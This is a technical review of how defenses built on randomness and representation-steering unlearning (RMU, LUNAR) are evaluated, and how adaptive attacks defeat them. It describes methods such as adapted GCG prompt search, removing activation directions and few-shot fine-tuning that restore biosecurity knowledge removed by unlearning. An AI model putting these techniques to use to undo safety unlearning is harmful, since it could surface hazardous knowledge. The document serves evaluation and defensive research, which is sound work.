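Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the best settings. The model averages its predictions over several transformed copies of each image. They measured its average accuracy over ten runs, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

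| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The improved attack still averages over draws but reduces the noise in the gradients. It averages the model's raw scores before computing the loss, gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that vary most between draws, and combines several rates of momentum. On Imagenette, momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. Accuracy kept falling for more than a thousand steps.

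The improvements gained only four points over standard EOT on CIFAR-10, but 64 on Imagenette. An evaluator could not have told from the standard attack's result alone which case applied. EOT gives an attack the right objective, but the attack can still fall far short of optimizing it.

The random defense's remaining 29.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is substantial, since an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero under the same attack limit. An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 45.30%. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.68% on Imagenette, where 50 attack steps per training example were too few to produce strong adversarial examples.

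AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, did poorly because its attacks usually stop attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. This saves time on a deterministic model, but on a randomized one the attack may stop at a chance misclassification and return an image that the model classifies correctly on the next run. Even the suite's mode for randomized models, which averages 20 draws, left accuracy at 88.62% on Imagenette, barely lower than with no attack.

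BaRT's original version, which includes transformations without usable gradients, is harder to judge. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) attacked it on CIFAR-10 with momentum and averaged gradients. Accuracy was 3.4% when the defense applied one transformation, 15% with five and 43.5% with ten. More transformations could make the model more robust, but they also make the gradients noisier and harder to approximate, and these results can't separate the two effects.

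### Repeated attempts and fixed seeds

Randomness can also help the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who submits the same image again and again. If the model is right with probability p on each independent try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N. A p of 0.95 becomes 0.36 after 20 tries. The paper calls this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. (The leak@k score applies similar reasoning to language models that sample their answers.)

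A deterministic version of the same defense reuses one random draw for every input, so it gives the same answer each time an input is retried. This removes the attacker's advantage from repeated tries without changing the defense's average accuracy on a single try.

The fall to 0.36 is the worst case for a model with an average accuracy of 95%. A model that is always right on half the images and right 90% of the time on the rest has the same average, but it would be right on all 20 tries for about 56% of the images. To measure the real effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. Even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies, repeated tries reduced accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise. This comparison assumes that the attacker never changes the image. An attacker can still try variations against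 a fixed-seed model, and any that works will work every time.

Deterministic versions are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues exhaustively searched small slices of the space around an image, then checked whether PGD could find the same adversarial examples. In an ordinary network, PGD with ten restarts found nearly all the vulnerable images. In a network defended by k-Winners-Take-All, it found 86%, while the exhaustive search found 95%, a sign that the defense was masking gradients. The slices had at most six dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so this method can detect a poor attack but can't establish that a model is robust.

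To see whether the randomness itself protected against white-box attacks, they compared fixed-seed and random versions of three defenses. Two were about equally robust either way. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, compared with 88% for the original random version. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and three seeds matched the original.

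Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from the cleaning and little from the randomness. But if the attacker computes a gradient under one seed and the model switches to another, the gradient may point the wrong way. The rise from 67% to 83% could therefore mean that two seeds were enough to disrupt the attack. If the attack was weak to begin with, even the 67% figure would overstate the model's robustness.

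### DiffPure under better attacks

Later evaluations suggest it was. Nie and colleagues, who proposed DiffPure in 2022, reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. To save memory, they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps by solving an equation backwards and can accumulate numerical errors.

When Lee and Kim computed gradients through their shortened cleaning process instead of with the adjoint method, accuracy under PGD with EOT over 20 draws fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack with the same gradients left accuracy at 63.60%, so the choice of attack also mattered. BPDA, which treated the cleaning as if it changed nothing, left it at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that BPDA's approximation is poor here because diffusion considerably changes even an unaltered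 image, while blurring and compression leave an image close to the original.

*DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) used other ways around the memory problem and reported 46.88% and 45.83%, almost the same as Lee and Kim. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, disputed both the attacks and the scoring behind these figures, which might otherwise suggest that DiffPure's true robustness is about 46%. They argued that averaging gradients over all the random cleanings can cancel out the useful directions, since only some cleanings leave an image vulnerable. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones and counts as successful if the classifier is wrong after even one of several random cleanings.

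*DiffBreak* accepted the objection to scoring but not the one to averaging. It found errors in every earlier implementation of exact gradients it examined, including one that ran the forward and backward passes at slightly different time steps. With the errors fixed, a standard attack did about as well as DiffHammer's. Under majority voting the two differed by 3 images out of 256 on DiffPure, and on GDMP the standard attack was clearly stronger.

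| Attack on DiffPure | Rule for a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One cleaning is right | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT, shorter process | One cleaning is right | 46.84% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten is right | 39.45% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten are right | 17.19% |

The evaluations differ in details such as the classifier, but the last two rows come from the same experiment, so the gap between them is due to the scoring rule. On unaltered images the stricter rule gave 89.06%, so chance alone explains little of the fall to 17.19%. But the attack checked ten cleanings at every step and stopped at the first misclassification, so an image had many more than ten opportunities to fail. Ten resubmissions of a finished adversarial example might succeed less often.

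*DiffBreak* also reduced majority-vote accuracy to about 3% or less with smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels. It limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel, so this result concerns a different threat model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, removed the randomness entirely by giving the attacker the actual noise values. One version of DiffPure uses noise to corrupt the image and again while cleaning it. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the corrupting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. Lucas and colleagues had described the initial noise as the only random component. If their seed fixed only that noise, some randomness remained in their "deterministic" version, which would help explain its 67%.

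Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure with fresh noise kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT, but only 23.7% under attack when they fixed all the noise. The noise accounted for about 170 times as much variation in the cleaned image as changes to the input did, so a gradient computed for one draw is of little use against the next. Even the EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for the draw used in the test. Liu and Wei conclude that most of DiffPure's apparent robustness is gradient masking that EOT cannot remove.

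That conclusion depends on what the attacker may know. An attacker who can't predict the random draw has to find an image that works on average. If the noise is fresh and secret, as the usual threat model allows, some of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% is real protection. Against an attacker who has learned the seed, 23.7% is the relevant figure. EOT with more draws might also close part of the gap without knowledge of the seed, and Liu and Wei's own theory predicts that a better-aligned attack would.

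Evaluators still often use few draws. *NADD* (2026) proposes another diffusion defense and tests it with 20 draws per step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies AI agents reading web-shop pages, tests a simpler defense that adds random noise to the page images. Accuracy was 39.6% against attackers who did not know about the defense, but only 12.1% against an adaptive attack that used two draws. That test covered just 60 pages, and two draws may be far too few for a diffusion model with much larger internal variation.

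### Randomized smoothing

A better attack could lower any of these figures. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, offers a proof instead. The defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label A, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up B. No perturbation shorter than

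$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The proof works because moving an image by a distance d moves its cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so no classifier can give them very different label probabilities. At worst, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and the probability of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). A remains the most probable label as long as the first value is larger than the second, and solving for d gives R.

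With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual limit of 0.031 gives a perturbation of length 1.72, well outside that radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.012, or 3 brightness steps out of 256.

The proof needs the true probabilities, which a developer can only estimate by sampling. Suppose all of 100 noisy copies get label A. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.933, which with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.9. Certificates therefore take a lot of computation, and they describe an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A real vote over 100 copies can occasionally give the wrong label, which is why repeated tries worked in the tests by Lucas and colleagues.

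The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the certificate. (Certified unlearning also combines noise with a proof.) But Lucas and colleagues note that fixing the random seed voids the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can optimize against those exact noisy copies. In their experiments, PGD did no better against the fixed-seed version once each vote included about five copies, so the two versions had the same measured robustness even though only the random version had a proof.

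## Unlearning that steers representations to a random vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) also uses a random vector, but draws it only once, before training. The finished model therefore produces the same activations and gradients each time it processes a given prompt. Early gradient-guided attacks on RMU models still failed. The leading explanation is that the gradients almost vanish, a problem that had already made several adversarial defenses look stronger than they were.

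### How RMU works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the token's representation, which each layer reads and adds to. RMU trains the model so that, at one fairly early layer, every token of hazardous text gets the same meaningless representation.

Li and colleagues build this target from a vector u. They draw its entries independently from the range 0 to 1, then scale the vector to length 1. A constant c sets the length of the target. The forget loss is

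$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

where M_updated(t) is the chosen layer's representation of token t in the model under training, and L_x is the number of tokens in text x. The loss is the squared distance from the target, averaged over tokens. It reaches zero only if every token of every forget-set text ends up at c·u, whatever the text is about.

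A second term protects the rest of the model's knowledge. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on text from the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

RMU minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The forget set consists of biology papers and documents from GitHub, and the retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity, but RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, since training on similar text could restore the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

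Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the usual choice is layer 7, so the other 29 layers stay unchanged. RMU lowered this model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The loss was concentrated in related subjects, with sharp drops on MMLU's virology and computer security questions.

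The vector's length affects later layers, as does its direction. A layer normally rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Suppose that what remains of a token's original content has length 1, and that RMU has added a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the content has about 15% of its usual strength, and the rest of the signal is the same for every hazardous prompt. The later layers' weights are unchanged, but very little of the original content reaches them.

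Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, observed this steering in Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's representations diverged sharply from the original model's right after layer 7, and their length jumped at the same point. Arditi and Chughtai call the added vector "junk". The model's answers turned into gibberish, such as long runs of line breaks.

The random vector's direction is partly predictable because none of its entries are negative. Any two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An attacker who knew how the vector was drawn but not its values could guess a vector with equal entries and be only about 30 degrees off.

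Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that RMU is effective only in early layers. With the target's length, c, fixed at 6.5, forget-set representations in layers 3 to 10 were initially shorter than the target, and training stretched them toward it. In later layers they were initially longer than 6.5, and training barely moved them. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the representation's length in the original model, five times in their main results. Applied at layer 7, it reduced biosecurity accuracy to 23.7% and MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 28.8% and 56.8% for RMU.

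### Why gradient-guided attacks lose their way

Li and colleagues tested RMU with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of text to add to a prompt. They tried one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt on Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model. The attack got the correct answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computation. (Li and colleagues had reported the same resistance to jailbreaks for CUT, the method they used before RMU.) The original model has no junk vector, so the attack's success there is little evidence of whether it could work on a model that has one.

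Dang and colleagues explain the failure by following the attacker's gradient back through the model. An attacker can change a pixel by a small amount but has to replace a token entirely, so the attack uses gradients only as a guide. Let J be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the answer the attacker wants, and let e_i encode which token is at position i. The gradient of J with respect to e_i estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss. The attack tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

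Now split the model at the layer that RMU targets. Write h(x) for that layer's representation of the prompt x, and g for everything the later layers do, so that the attacker's loss is J(g(h(x))). Dang and colleagues assume that unlearning has gone well, which means that for any hazardous prompt

$$h(x)=c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small random error. No choice of tokens can change c·u, because RMU fixed it before training. If ε were exactly zero, the later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous prompt. The loss would then be constant, and its gradient zero. In a real model, the attacker's gradient comes entirely from the error:

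$$\nabla_{e_i}J\big(g(h(x))\big)\approx\nabla_{e_i}(J\circ g)(c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as }\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\to\mathbf{0}$$

As the unlearning becomes more accurate, the error shrinks and the gradient approaches zero. The attack then ranks replacements by what Dang and colleagues call "unreliable, uninformative gradient signals", and this may be hardly better than picking them at random.

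The last step doesn't quite follow, because a small error can still change quickly. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope reaches 1. The gradient vanishes only if the error is also insensitive to the choice of tokens. That is plausible for a network that has learned to send many different texts to one point, but the experiment Dang and colleagues cite as support is Li and colleagues' test with two prompts. Dang and colleagues' own measurements support the assumption about h(x), at least for large c, when nearly all forget-set representations pointed in almost the same direction as u.

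The argument also applies to Adaptive RMU, except that the target's length varies with the prompt. The gradient can therefore carry some information, but only about that length.

### Vanishing gradients in a deterministic model

Dang and colleagues offer this as the reason RMU is robust. It also meets half of the definition of obfuscated gradients, since the method's design makes the gradients useless to an attacker. The other half is whether successful attacks exist anyway, which can't be settled by an argument about gradients. This argument describes the loss around prompts that the model already treats as hazardous. It doesn't apply to other prompts for the same knowledge that may not send the representation to c·u.

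Because the vector is random, an evaluator might mistake RMU for a randomized defense and reach for expectation over transformation (EOT). But an RMU model makes no random draws while it runs. Twenty gradients for the same prompt would be twenty copies of the same near-zero vector, and averaging them would change nothing. (A chatbot may still pick its words at random, but only after the network has computed their probabilities.)

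RMU masks gradients by making them vanish, as Defense-GAN did, so the attacks that got around Defense-GAN are a better guide to testing it. Athalye and colleagues searched only among images that the defense left unchanged. The equivalent for RMU is to search for prompts that never trigger the random vector. An attacker with the weights can also remove the vector from the model's activations, which tests what knowledge remains in the rest of the network.

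### An adaptive test of RMU

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that both approaches worked. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and measured how much accuracy they could restore on the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP. To detect knowledge that the model would not state in its output, they counted the most probable of the four options as its answer.

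They also trained two other versions of Zephyr-7B for comparison. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable variant of gradient ascent that makes the hazardous answers less likely. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training, to make the model prefer refusing over giving the correct answer. The original model's accuracy was 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
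|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adapted prompt attack | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Intervention on activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The prompt attack is the most similar to the one that had failed. Łucki and colleagues changed the failed attack's loss function and had it search for text that keeps the model from recognizing the topic as hazardous. This restored about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. They optimized the text on only six questions, but it worked across the benchmark. Successful prompts therefore exist even though the original attack didn't find them, which meets the definition of gradient masking. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based unlearning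 can look better than it is under the standard version of the attack, because noise in the representations disrupts it.

But the two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues tried to get Yi-34B to write out the answer, while Łucki and colleagues checked which option Zephyr-7B gave the highest probability. The text that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other text did restore that ability, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The attack shows that the knowledge survived RMU, but it is weaker evidence that someone could use that knowledge through the prompt alone.

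Arditi and Chughtai introduced the intervention on activations. They estimated the junk vector for each subject by comparing the original and RMU models on hazardous prompts, then prevented the RMU model from using that direction. Its answers became coherent again, and it regained about 71% of the lost accuracy on biosecurity and 45% on cybersecurity. Normalization in later layers may help explain this, since it scales the remaining content back up once the junk is gone.

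Arditi and Chughtai took the 29% they couldn't recover as a sign that RMU also unlearns at a deeper level. They suggested that training had repurposed neurons that had processed hazardous topics, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. When Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer instead of the same one throughout, biosecurity accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. At least for biosecurity, the missing 29% seems to have reflected the limits of the first attack.

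Reading answers from intermediate layers recovered almost nothing from the RMU model. Li and colleagues had found the same with linear probes, and concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But these tests examine what the model has computed for a particular prompt, which can be much less than its weights allow it to compute. In the original Zephyr-7B, the correct answer becomes readable at about layer 19. RMU disrupts the signal at layer 7, so the later layers may never compute the answer, leaving nothing for a probe to find. Those layers can still function normally once the disruption is removed.

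Fine-tuning gave a similar result even without hazardous text. Ten examples from the retain set, which is built not to overlap with the forget set, raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. A thousand such examples fully restored all three models. Feng and colleagues' warning that an attack may teach a model the answers hardly applies to ten examples on other topics.

RMU had higher accuracy than the refusal-trained DPO model under all four attacks that changed the prompt, the activations or the weights, so someone with the weights could undo it more easily than ordinary safety training. NPO resisted the attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also did more general damage, reducing MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, so the model may have lost some hazardous knowledge along with much else. The attacks may also have been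 less suited to NPO.

An attack has to match the way a method hides knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests six models that had unlearned the same biosecurity material and reports a clean "refusal direction" in only one, a variant of RMU. Removing that direction cut the model's refusals from 98% to zero. The same attack had no clear target in the other five models, including standard RMU, so its failure there would not have been evidence that the knowledge was gone.

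### Black-box use and white-box tests

RMU's developers had in mind a narrower setting, in which a company keeps the weights private and customers see only outputs and token scores. Customers may also fine-tune the model through the company's service, but the company can apply RMU afterwards, just before deploying the model. Replying to Arditi and Chughtai, one of the developers said that the RMU paper had mostly addressed this case and welcomed tests against a broader set of attackers. The paper concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", in the sense of concealing knowledge, because the method changes only three layers.

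Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more access, who can change the weights, intervene on the activations and consult the original model from before unlearning. Not every attack needs all of this. Fine-tuning and removing weights don't require the original model, and neither does one version of their activation attack. The prompt attack uses the original model to find its text, but submitting that text takes no special access. Someone who has only the RMU model can also make a substitute for the original by fine-tuning away the unlearning.

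If a company keeps its weights private and reapplies RMU after every round of fine-tuning, the results of 64.7% and 62.4% do not refute its behavioral claim. The 53.9% result comes closer to refuting it, but the attacker would have to develop the text on a different model and hope that it also worked on the company's.

RMU has done better in black-box tests. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used techniques such as adding worked examples to the prompt, and Łucki and colleagues describe the amount of knowledge these techniques recovered as moderate. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight methods across three model families and finds RMU robust to simple changes to the prompt. One of those changes restored 57.3% accuracy in a model unlearned with another method, ELM. These results support the behavioral claim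 only weakly, because simple prompts that aren't designed around how RMU works are not an adaptive attack.

The objection doesn't support the informational claim, because what the weights contain doesn't depend on who can see them. It is also weaker for open-weight models, where everyone has white-box access. Li and colleagues recommended unlearning hazardous knowledge from these models too before release, but noted that users could still teach it to the model again.

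### Noise to protect ordinary questions

A forget-set term in an ordinary question can also trigger RMU by accident. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by 19.0% for RMU, 30.2% for Adaptive RMU, and an average of 43.3% for six methods based on preference optimization, including versions of NPO. RMU's accuracy fell further as its constant c increased. A large c also brings the representations closest to a single direction, so the setting that best fits the vanishing-gradient argument also makes the model least reliable in everyday use.

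Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes the target in the retain loss. At each training step, it adds a small Gaussian vector δ to the frozen model's representation of retain-set text. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to stray forget-set terms. RNA recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7% for Adaptive RMU, with little change in scores on WMDP or unaltered MMLU questions.

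The theory behind RNA is less persuasive than these results. Under several approximations, it puts the probability that the model resists the effect of a forget-set term at

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left((1+r)\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\right)$$

where ν is the variance of the added noise, η is the variance of the disturbance that the term causes, and r is the size of the loss's gradient with the term divided by its size without it. This can never exceed one half. With equal variances and gradients of equal size, it is about 35%.

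The theorem also assumes that the finished model's representations contain the noise. RMU's retain loss gives little reason to expect this. If z is the model's representation and z_ref the frozen model's, then because the noise averages to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left\|z-(z_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\right\|^2=\left\|z-z_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2+\mathbb{E}\left\|\delta\right\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so on average the noise leaves the training signal unchanged. For RMU, any benefit would have to come from random fluctuations between training steps, which the theorem does not describe.

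The main claim for RNA is that it keeps answers to retained questions stable, and the threat model is a black-box user with no hostile intent. Dang and colleagues state that current unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and that RNA doesn't erase it either. The evidence for the main claim is accuracy on harmless questions, which doesn't depend on an attack failing, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. They also suggest in one remark that RNA makes forget-set terms an unreliable way to recover forgotten knowledge. Testing that would require an adaptive attack, but EOT would again be the wrong tool because the noise is present only during training.

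### Redirection without a random vector

LUNAR (LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection) retrains one weight matrix so that forget-set prompts produce the internal states in which the model normally says it doesn't know the answer. Because LUNAR steers toward these states rather than a random vector, the model declines in fluent sentences where an RMU model would produce gibberish. The LUNAR paper reports that the method resisted several white-box attacks.

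A 2026 re-test of LUNAR used Llama-2-7B and a benchmark of invented legal contracts from LUNAR's original evaluation. An attack with access to both the original and the unlearned weights restored all the forgotten answers by removing a single direction from the activations. A second version of the attack worked without the original model or knowledge of which layer LUNAR had edited. It compared activations for prompts the model declined with those for prompts it answered, and they differed most at the edited layer. The direction estimated there was almost identical to the one found with full access, and removing it restored 45% of the answers.

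LUNAR has much the same weakness as RMU. Both methods change a small part of the network so that it redirects the representations of hazardous prompts to a predictable target, and an attacker who finds the redirection can reverse it. LUNAR's target is not random, so looking for randomness would not have exposed this weakness.

The re-test also trained the LUNAR model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that resembled the correct ones. The share of correct answers on a single try rose from about 5% to 60%, mostly through changes to layers before the edited one. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the reward depended on the correct answers. All these figures come from synthetic contracts and an edit to a single layer. Knowledge learned from many sources, or an edit spread over several layers, could be harder to recover.

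## Randomness at generation time in unlearned models

An RMU model computes the same word probabilities each time it processes a prompt, but a chatbot normally picks its words at random according to those probabilities. Unlearning can therefore leave an erased fact unlikely but still possible as an answer, and a user who asks often enough may get it. Most benchmarks miss this because they score only one answer per question, generated by choosing the most likely word at each step.

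### Greedy decoding and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, which becomes a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature setting. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Many services also apply a top-p limit, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

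Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an unlearned model gives a wrong first word a probability of 90% and the first word of the erased answer 10%. Greedy decoding never produces the erased answer, while sampling starts it one time in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises both probabilities to the fifth power before rescaling them, which reduces the chance of starting the erased answer to about 0.002%. A top-p limit of 0.2 excludes the erased answer entirely, because the wrong word alone exceeds the limit. The model's weights are the same in every case, so a test's settings can determine whether unlearning seems to have worked.

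### Bounding the rate of leaks

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample n answers to a prompt instead of one, count the number S that leak, and compute an upper limit on the probability that the next answer will leak. The limit is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, and it holds with confidence 1 − α whatever the model's probabilities are.

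They normally used 1,024 answers and 99% confidence. If none of the answers leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.45%. This is weak assurance against a persistent user, because at that rate 100 answers would include at least one leak about 36% of the time. Their second bound, for scores that measure partial leakage, is looser. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n) to the observed share of leaking answers, so it cannot fall below 4.7% with the same settings.

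Their main case study was a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a limit that high requires about 80 leaking answers, so sampling error alone can't explain it. However, some of those keywords may have been lucky guesses, and the study didn't include a comparison model that had never been trained on the books.

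On the TOFU benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, Scholten and colleagues found pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores on a question but very different distributions of sampled answers. For gradient ascent, the average score under sampling matched the greedy score, and the risk came from the spread around that average.

### Making answers less varied

Their remedy is to reduce that spread. They add two terms to an existing unlearning loss:

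$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[H]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[H]$$

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token is certain. The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes answers to forget-set questions less varied, while λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps other answers varied. Another rule sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens exceeds 0.9.

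Strong regularization reduced the variety of answers to forget-set questions almost to zero, usually with little loss of general usefulness. With λ_f at its maximum, a score for general usefulness fell from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model unlearned 10% of the authors, and from 0.503 to 0.469 when it unlearned 5%.

This training supports the claim that ordinary users will see fewer leaks, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. If the likeliest answer is wrong, the model now repeats it, and sampling reveals no more than greedy decoding did. The training has disabled the sampling test much as a defense with masked gradients disables an attack. It also makes the model less like one retrained without the data, whose guesses would vary between tries.

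In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object that unlearning should keep answers varied and remove only the sensitive ones. They also tested adding an entropy term to negative preference optimization (NPO) and found slightly more leakage than with NPO alone. With the term, the chance of a leak rose from 24.6% for one answer to 76.4% for 128, while with NPO alone it rose from 20.6% to 74.5%. If the model had nearly always given the same answer, drawing more answers would not have raised the chance so much, so the training evidently hadn't made the answers uniform. This may be because they used a tenth of the original learning rate. Their objection stands in principle, but this experiment adds little support for it.

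### The leak@k score

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure what repeated asking can achieve. If S_1 to S_k are the leakage scores of k independently sampled answers, each between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right]$$

When each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. The same quantity matters when someone resubmits an image to a randomized classifier.

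The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k answers and take the highest score, but this is noisy. They instead draw a larger number n, usually 200. If c of these leak, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no leak. Each set is itself a fair sample of k independent answers, so the average over all the sets is correct on average too, and it varies less than the result from any one set. For partial scores, the same averaging gives

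$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,s_{(i)}$$

where s_(1) to s_(n) are the scores in ascending order. Each score is weighted by the share of sets in which it is the highest.

Suppose 4 of 200 answers leak, a rate of 2%. For 50 tries the estimate is

$$1-\frac{150\cdot149\cdot148\cdot147}{200\cdot199\cdot198\cdot197}\approx0.69$$

A test that reported only the average would put the leakage at 2%, although someone who asked 50 times would probably get the fact. Putting the observed rate into the usual formula, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, gives a lower figure of 64%. This estimate is too low on average because the chance of avoiding every leak is a curved function of the rate, so errors in the estimated rate don't cancel out.

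An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Four leaks in 200 tries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.55% to 5%, so the chance of a leak in 50 tries could be between 24% and 92%. But errors for single questions mostly average out over a benchmark. In 25 repeated evaluations of one model on TOFU, the standard deviation of leak@128 was only 0.7 percentage points.

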